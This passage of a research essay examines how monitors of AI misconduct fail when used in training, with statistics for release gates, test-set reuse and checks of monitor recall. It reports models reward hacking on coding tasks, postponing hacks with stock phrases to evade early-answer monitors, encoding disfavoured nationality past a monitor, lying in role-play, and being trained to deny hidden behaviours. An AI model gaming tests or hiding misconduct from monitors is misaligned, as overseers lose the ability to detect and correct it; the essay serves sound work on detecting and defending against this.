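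According to the reply, the share might rise that much because a model's values may become fixed early in training, before the model is capable enough to fake its way through a test. Pressure from the test at that stage might shape the values, whereas the same pressure later might only teach the model to hide them. The reply therefore suggests that a developer who does reject models should usually do so early in training.

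This is consistent with MacDermott's arithmetic, but it weakens the conclusion that training on a detector always fails. In the penalty experiments described earlier, putting a monitor in the reward sometimes made the model honest and sometimes ruined the monitor. Those experiments did not test whether early pressure fixes a model's values, so that idea, the reply's main reason for optimism, remains a conjecture.

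The reply's other recommendation is to use good tests on throwaway runs to find out which training ideas are bad. This is sensible if the runs are small and the developer keeps a different test for the final model. Otherwise, it is the same kind of learning from scores that produced the 17% in the table.

### How repeated use leaks a hidden test

MacDermott acknowledges that real developers don't draw ideas at random. They use earlier scores to choose what to try next, as machine-learning researchers have long done with their test data. The theory of reused test sets describes how much damage this can do.

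Machine-learning competitions are the clearest case. Kaggle, a company that hosts them, gives participants test examples without the labels. Participants submit predicted labels, and a public leaderboard shows their scores on some of the examples. Kaggle withholds the scores on the rest for the final ranking.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a participant can raise their score on a public leaderboard without learning anything about the task. The participant submits many lists of random yes-or-no labels and keeps every list that scores above 50%. Each kept list matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, so a majority vote among them matches more often still. With k submissions and n hidden labels, the false improvement grows in proportion to √(k/n). With the paper's 4,000 hidden labels, 400 random submissions should bring the vote's score to about 57%, though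 it would still score 50% on any other examples.

The attack works because every score reveals a little about the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, reveals less by publishing a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. The largest possible error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so going from a hundred submissions to ten thousand adds little to it.

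Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that ordinary, well-meant analysis can cause the same problem. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both datasets, then picked the 500 that best predicted the label in the training data. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new examples. The held-out data no longer gave a valid test of the classifier because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes.

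Dwork and colleagues' solution, called Thresholdout, compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they don't, the analyst receives the held-out result with random noise added. After a fixed number of disagreements, Thresholdout stops answering. In the experiment on random data, this prevented the false result.

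They also analysed a simpler program, SparseValidate, that answers only yes or no. The proof works by counting the sequences of answers an analyst could have seen, and the same reasoning applies to a release gate. Suppose the gate reports scores to the nearest percentage point. After five failed models there are about ten billion possible sequences of scores, and each could lead the team to build a different sixth model. If the gate reports only "pass" or "fail", and the process ends at the first pass, the team can reach a sixth model only after five failures. The sixth model then can't depend on which scenarios happened to be in the test.

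The remaining risk is that a model that should fail passes by luck, and the developer can calculate the chance of this. Suppose the gate uses 1,000 scenarios and fails any model that the monitor flags in more than 10 of them. A model that the monitor would flag in 2% of all such scenarios should get about 20 flags, and has roughly a 1% chance of getting 10 or fewer. If the developer tests ten models like this, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%. Doubling both the number of scenarios and the number of allowed flags lowers each model's chance of passing to below 0.1%.

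These guarantees cover only sampling error. They ensure that the monitor would also rarely flag a passing model on new scenarios of the same kind. If the monitor has a blind spot, the model can exploit it just as well on the new scenarios, and handling the test set more carefully will not reveal this.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents based on Claude developed models for eight machine-learning tasks. Some agents saw a full score for each attempt, while others got one bit of feedback, which was whether the attempt had beaten the best so far. The agents with one-bit feedback did at least as well on all eight tasks, so one bit per attempt was enough to guide an effective search. This helps when the score measures what the developer wants, but a search for models that pass a flawed monitor might be just as effective.

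### Why test sets have lasted longer than expected

In practice, reused test sets have held up much better than the worst case suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used to compare classifiers for almost ten years. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

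The classifiers' ranking hardly changed on the new tests, and each point of improvement on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If researchers had tuned their classifiers to the old pictures, the latest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder and that reuse of the old tests was an unlikely cause of the drop.

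Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They found little sign of overfitting, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. Among the best submissions, any effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or a public set that differed systematically from the final one. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

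Results on tuning are slightly less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) studied automated searches for the best training settings and found some overfitting to the validation scores in about 40% of runs.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers avoid the worst case because they mostly use a test to check whether a new idea clearly beats the last one, which is close to what the Ladder does. Bertran and colleagues offer a related explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had one agent summarise another's method in 32 tokens, then gave the summary to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases the fresh agent roughly matched or beat the original.

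The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen, often because they had trained on the validation examples. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a summary of the method. Checking for this loss identified all 38 cases and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

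This reassurance applies only partly to a release gate. The history of benchmarks is good evidence that a developer can reuse test scenarios for a while without making them unreliable, but it is much weaker evidence that a monitor will stay reliable when it is repeatedly used to select models. ImageNet labels are usually right, so a classifier that scores better is normally a better classifier. A monitor's verdicts on a model's reasoning, however, may be systematically wrong, and a model can pass by hiding its misconduct.

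A test set can also be too small even when it has many examples. One of the Kaggle exceptions had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. A gate with 4,000 prompts written around seven basic situations has the same weakness, because a model may behave well in those seven for reasons that don't apply in other situations.

### Choosing the best of many private versions

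A leaderboard based on people's opinions resembles a monitor more closely than a leaderboard based on correct labels does. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

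To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other companies' or laboratories' models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Both gaps are within the range that chance could produce, and chance is what a company exploits when it submits many versions and keeps one score. If each score had a random error of about 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. (The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggest larger gains, but it gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 for 20.)

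Private tests also give companies data to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a benchmark closely correlated with the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved little. The model had become better at what Arena users reward, much as a model trained on a monitor's past decisions might get better at passing the monitor.

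A release gate that picks the model with the highest monitor score is worse than one that accepts the first model above a threshold. Like best-of-n sampling of single answers, picking the highest score favours whatever produces extreme scores, including luck and the monitor's blind spots. A model that the monitor never flags may be unusually honest or unusually good at keeping its plans out of its reasoning.

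### Rules for a release gate

The following rules keep a gate as close as possible to MacDermott's fresh draws.

1. Fix the threshold, the scenarios and the monitor's prompt before testing the first model. In the gate with 1,000 scenarios, raising the limit from 10 flags to 15 after a near miss would increase a bad model's chance of passing from about 1% to about 15%.

2. Tell the training team only whether the model passed. Someone outside the team can read the flagged answers, and may have to if they reveal something dangerous. Once the details reach the people who design the training, the developer should treat those scenarios as development data and replace them in the gate.

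3. Count every use, including informal ones and tests of early checkpoints, and set a maximum in advance. The count should cover the whole company. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, even with the Ladder, the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. Ten teams that share their results are in much the same position as one participant with ten accounts. The record should also include every failure, as Singh and colleagues recommend for Chatbot Arena, because a pass on the first attempt is much better evidence than a pass on the sixth.

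4. Keep a reserve test that uses a different kind of monitor, and run it only on models that have passed the gate. It can distinguish the two explanations for a rising pass rate. With a reserve test that is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors, about 83% of passing models should also pass the reserve if the training has really improved, but only about 23% if misaligned models have learned to get through. One model's result can't settle the matter, but several can. In the bad case, a model that passes both tests still has a 64% chance of being aligned, up from 17%.

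5. After a failure, start again with a new training approach and don't patch the failed model until it passes. Return to MacDermott's 100 runs, and suppose the team patches the 82 models that failed. If the patch changes only what the test can see, it might get the one aligned model and half of the 81 misaligned ones through. About 60 models would now pass, and only 10 of them would be aligned, which is 17% again. A patch is better than a fresh attempt only if it cures models more often than it hides the problem, and the test that the patch was designed to pass can't show which it did.

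The last rule is the hardest to follow. Changing the random seed or a few settings doesn't count as a new approach, because the next model will probably share the flaw. Repeating all of training may cost too much, so most developers would restart from the same pretrained model, and their attempts would share any flaw that pretraining introduced. Anthropic's practice of recreating a problem in a small separate evaluation and testing fixes on that is a reasonable compromise. It lets the developer learn from the failure without using the gate's own scenarios to search for a fix. But the resulting model is still not a fresh draw, so the developer should trust its pass less than Bayes' rule would suggest.

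## Checking whether a monitor still works after training

When a monitor flags less misbehavior during training, the model may be misbehaving less or the monitor may be missing more of it. Zhou and Tao got both outcomes with the same monitor and training settings by changing only the random seed.

### The same score with and without widespread hacking

Zhou and Tao trained Llama 3.1 8B on short Python problems. Each problem came with one visible test, and the reward depended mainly on passing it. The model could write a general solution or hard-code the result that the test expected. Each problem also had two hidden tests that did not affect the reward. An answer that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one counted as a hack.

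One of the three monitors was a linear activation probe. The other two, SCL and Cut, measured how early in its reasoning the model reached its answer, because a hard-coded result doesn't need to be worked out. Both cut the chain of thought short, had the model answer immediately, repeated this four times and counted how often the new answer matched the original one. SCL did this at five points in the reasoning, and Cut did it at one point, a quarter of the way through. A high score was suspicious because it meant the model had reached its answer early.

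All three monitors had passed the same offline test on 256 answers, half of them hacks. The test measured AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a random hack a higher score than a random honest answer. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. The probe got 0.78, SCL 0.75 and Cut 0.73. A prompted judge got about 0.5, so it wasn't used in training. Each monitor was then used in three training runs to penalise answers it scored highly.

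| Monitor in training | Typical score at the end | Answers that hack, in each run |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 1, measured with SCL | 98% |
| SCL | 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Cut | 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |
| Probe | About a billionth | 95%, 97%, 96% |

The median score was zero in all six SCL and Cut runs, while the share of hacks ranged from 9% to 94%. Average scores were no more helpful, because the Cut run with 93% hacks averaged 0.02, while the two Cut runs with few hacks averaged 0.13 and 0.15.

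In the SCL and Cut runs with widespread hacking, almost every chain of thought opened with stock phrases about reading the tests, planning in steps or describing the function. When the monitor cut the reasoning short, the model hadn't yet settled on an answer, so the score was zero even though the model went on to cheat. The penalty applied only to answers that settled earlier than the average for the same problem, so the model could avoid it by postponing the hack. A rule requiring at least 40 words of reasoning also left room for the stock phrases.

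The probe failed because it read the activations at a different position in training than in the offline test. In the offline test it read them at the end of the code, but in training it read them after an extra exchange that asked whether the model had responded truthfully and supplied the answer "Yes". At that position the score was close to zero from the first recorded step, before the model could have learned to evade the probe. These runs were in effect unmonitored, so they can't show whether a working probe would have helped.

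A developer can catch this kind of mistake before training by passing known hacks and known honest answers through the exact code that the run will use. If both get the same score, the monitor isn't working. It is also a warning sign if the monitor never flags anything. A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate should flag about 5 of every 100 honest answers, and the chance that it flags none of the 100 is 0.6%.

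With three runs per monitor, the experiment shows that both outcomes can occur but not how often. All the runs also used a very weak KL penalty, a setting in which earlier work had found evasion common, and the runs with little hacking might have developed more if training had continued. *SimHack* (2026), which recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems, found that when hacking takes off depends on the training recipe and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to hack. A clean result from one run is therefore weak evidence about another, even if only the seed differs.

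### Outcome tests

The hidden tests were the only diagnostic Zhou and Tao tried that distinguished the three runs with little hacking from the others. In those three runs, 70% to 79% of the answers that passed the visible test also passed the hidden tests, compared with at most 3% in the other runs.

The first check should be an outcome test like this, which judges the model's behaviour independently of the monitor. The coding team could run each finished program against a second set of tests, in a separate process that the program can't alter, and compare the failures with the monitor's flags on the same answers. This gives the model's current rate of misconduct and the monitor's recall on it. The second set of tests has to stay out of the reward, or training will optimise for passing it too.

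Hidden tests can still misclassify programs. A genuine attempt with a bug can fail them, and a program that hard-codes enough cases can pass. In one of the SCL runs, 86 of the 113 hacks were something other than simple hard-coding, and Zhou and Tao couldn't identify them, so someone needs to read a sample of the failures. If a language model does the outcome test, people should check its verdicts as well. In Wong and colleagues' medical and biography tasks, human reviewers agreed with 96% of 50 medical verdicts and 88.5% of the fact checks.

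Many kinds of misconduct have no automatic test, so people have to review the answers. If they review only the flagged ones, they can't learn what the monitor missed. Suppose the monitor flags 20 of 10,000 answers, and 15 turn out to be misconduct. A reviewer then reads 300 random unflagged answers and finds no misconduct. With 95% confidence, the share of misconduct among unflagged answers is below 1%, but that still allows for up to about 100 missed cases among the 9,980. The monitor's recall could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 100%.

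### Seeded cases

A developer can avoid this problem by planting known examples of misconduct among ordinary answers and counting how many the monitor misses. If the monitor catches all of 300 independent examples, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of such cases, because a monitor with a 1% miss rate would have about a 5% chance of catching all 300.

The guarantee covers only misconduct like the seeded kind. If the 300 cases include 30 each of ten different hacks, the upper limit on the miss rate for any single hack is about 10%. If half of the model's real misconduct is of a kind missing from the set, the monitor could miss all of it, which would bring the overall miss rate to just over 50%.

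The easiest way to get seeded cases is to prompt a model to cheat, but prompted cases may not resemble the hacks that a model learns in training. Zhou and Tao cite work by Li and colleagues (2026) showing that monitors trained on prompted hacks may miss those that reinforcement learning produces. Wong and colleagues trained their medical probe on answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic, which may help explain why the probe had no effect when they used it as an ordinary penalty. Other ready-made examples can have the same weakness. The biography probe was trained on an existing collection of labelled hallucinations, and it missed most of the hallucinations that arose in the model's training.

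Hacks from trained models make better seeds. Wong and colleagues had a language model look for features that were more common in the hacks their judge missed. After training against the judge, 29% of hacks had a block of explanation after the code and 21% had printed test cases with labels, compared with 5% for each in unmonitored runs. Each feature they highlight correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains the evasion. But a developer can use such features to make pairs of seeded cases, such as the same overwrite with and without an explanation, and see whether the verdict changes.

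An evaluation should also report results separately for each kind of hack. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that leading language models are much worse at detecting hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than those visible in the form of the code. When a detector compares several transcripts at once, the share of hacks among them also strongly affects how well it does, so a test batch seeded with hacks shouldn't contain a much higher share of them than a real batch.

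Unless recall is measured separately for each kind of hack, a change in the mix of hacks can look like evasion. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of test overwrites and 40% of hard-coded answers, both before and after training. If overwrites make up 80% of hacks before training and 20% after, and hard-coded answers make up the rest, overall recall drops from 80% to 50%.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, seem to have found a real case of lower monitor recall without training against a monitor. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow written rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They then put these versions and the original through reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on coding tasks. On one set of test tasks, three different monitors caught fewer of the rule-trained models' hacks than of the original's, at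 the same 2% false-positive rate, probably because the rule-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. No monitor had contributed to the reward for hacking, so the lower recall wasn't a response to a monitor's penalty.

### Checking a probe's activations

If the monitor is a probe, a developer can also measure representation drift by running the same answers, both hacks and honest work, through the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores. If the average score falls from 0.8 to 0.5 for hacks and from 0.4 to 0.1 for honest answers, the probe probably still separates them and just needs a lower threshold. If the average for hacks falls to 0.4 while the average for honest answers stays at 0.4, the probe has stopped working on those texts.

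This comparison doesn't measure how much the model misbehaves. In the SCL run with 94% hacks, the probe's average score was slightly higher on the trained model's activations than on those of the model Zhou and Tao built the probe on. In the Cut run with 13% hacks, the average score fell from 0.22 to 0.08. A model can also evade a probe solely through what it writes, and then the misconduct won't show in either score.

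A developer may be able to replace a probe that has drifted. They use the outcome test to label hacks and honest answers from the trained model, then fit a fresh probe to the model's activations. If the fresh probe works on new problems, the activations still contain evidence of the misconduct. Probes that Wong and colleagues built from hacks in unmonitored training runs reached an AUROC of 0.98 in coding, 0.91 in the medical task and 0.92 in biographies.

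Those runs put no pressure on any probe, so they don't answer Nanda's question of whether a fresh probe would work after training against an old one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on using imperfect measures of good behaviour in training, predicts that a fresh probe would probably work well if the old one had stayed fixed throughout, but it offers no experiment to support this.

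With 4,000 activations per example and only 200 examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so a good fit is not informative until the probe has also worked on problems it wasn't fitted to. If it fails on those problems, the evidence may be gone from the activations, it may have moved into a form that a linear probe can't detect, or the developer may need more labels.

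### Comparing different monitors

The seeded cases can also show whether two monitors tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a judge and a probe each miss 60 of the 300 cases. If their misses were independent, about 12 cases would get past both. If 45 get past both, the probe misses three quarters of what the judge misses, so it adds little protection.

The overlap between what two monitors catch gives a rough estimate of the misconduct both missed. Suppose the judge finds 60 real hacks in a batch, the probe finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The probe caught 40 of the judge's 60, so its recall is about two thirds. Its 50 hacks are then about two thirds of the total, which is about 75. The two monitors found 70 between them, so they missed about five. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by tagging some fish and counting how many in the next catch have tags.

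The estimate is too low if the monitors tend to miss the same hacks, and a kind of hack that neither can detect won't affect it at all. Agreement between a judge and a probe is therefore more reassuring than agreement among four similar judges. If two monitors disagree, people can start by reading the answers that only one of them flags.

### Labelling intent

All these checks depend on knowing which cases are misconduct. Hidden tests can show that an answer failed, but not that the model was trying to deceive anyone, which is a serious obstacle to checking deception monitors. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

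In one example, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, and the reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities. During training, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got the information past the monitor. It may have been planning to conceal something, or may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording.

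Role-play makes labelling even harder. In a test that casts the model as a secret service agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president about a security breach, but it also wrote stage directions about its own posture and voice. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed it was fooling anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it stuck to this claim so firmly that its false statements about itself may have been sincere.

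Labelling a case as deceptive only when the model's reasoning openly admits to deception gives clear labels, but it marks every unstated deception as honest. A monitor that reacts only to talk of deceiving people would then get an excellent score. This labelling method is especially unreliable after training against a chain-of-thought monitor, because the training may have stopped the model from mentioning deception without stopping the deception itself.

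Coding has a milder version of the problem. Some of the hacks that Wong and colleagues saw defined a checking function that never reports a mismatch. A reviewer will call this cheating if the model's reasoning includes "let's hack", but could otherwise mistake it for a bug. When a model evades the monitor, the cases that remain therefore tend to be the ones people find hardest to label.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by labelling what the model did, for example whether its answer replaced the tests and failed the real ones, and treating intent as a separate question. To investigate intent, Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes too. If the coding model overwrites tests only when told that nobody will read the code, the behaviour is less likely to be a simple habit.

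### Measuring how damage spreads

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model at least know what an auditor should find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation. They had an AI agent try to identify each behaviour with 13 different sets of tools.

A comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests using these models to find out which detection methods fail together. Researchers would train a model against one method, then measure how much less often the behaviour occurs and how much worse the other methods have become at detecting it when it does. Repeating this for each method would help developers decide which monitors to hold back from training. A good version would use several seeds for each method. It would also include models trained for just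 as long without the penalty, because any further training might affect the monitors.

*AuditBench* already contains a partial test, because its models were also trained not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before this training, models confessed in about 51% of tests if they had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and in about 9% if they had learned it from example conversations. The stronger of two methods for training against confession, which penalised confessions as well as rewarding denials, reduced both rates to 2% or less.

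Models trained with the stronger method were also harder to audit, across behaviours and types of tool, so training a model not to answer one kind of question seems to have hindered other ways of investigating it. The damage was uneven. The most successful tool has the model continue raw text instead of replying as an assistant. With this tool, the agent found the right behaviour in 87% of audits after the weaker training and 83% after the stronger, on models that had learned from documents. Every model in the benchmark had some training of this kind, so the total damage could be larger than this comparison suggests.

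### What to do with the results

In the table, a monitor is quiet if it flags no more answers than its false-positive rate predicts, and an outcome test is clean if it finds little or no misconduct.

| Monitor | Outcome test | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Clean | The model behaves well on these tasks, or both checks have the same blind spot | Measure recall on seeded cases before relying on the monitor for anything else, and read a random sample of unflagged answers |
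| Quiet | Not clean | The monitor is missing real misconduct | Stop using its silence as evidence. Check that it receives the right input, then fix the environment and use the failures as labelled cases for a new monitor |
| Firing | Clean | False alarms, misconduct that the outcome test can't detect, or a model that considers cheating and decides against it | Have people read the flagged answers before anyone raises the threshold |
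| Firing | Not clean | Misconduct continues, and the monitor may be catching some of it | Check whether the flags and the failures are on the same answers, calculate recall, and fix the reward or environment. Don't add the last independent monitor to the reward |
| Quiet or firing | None available | The number of flags can't settle the matter | Combine seeded cases, random human review and a second monitor with a different kind of input, and treat the result as provisional |
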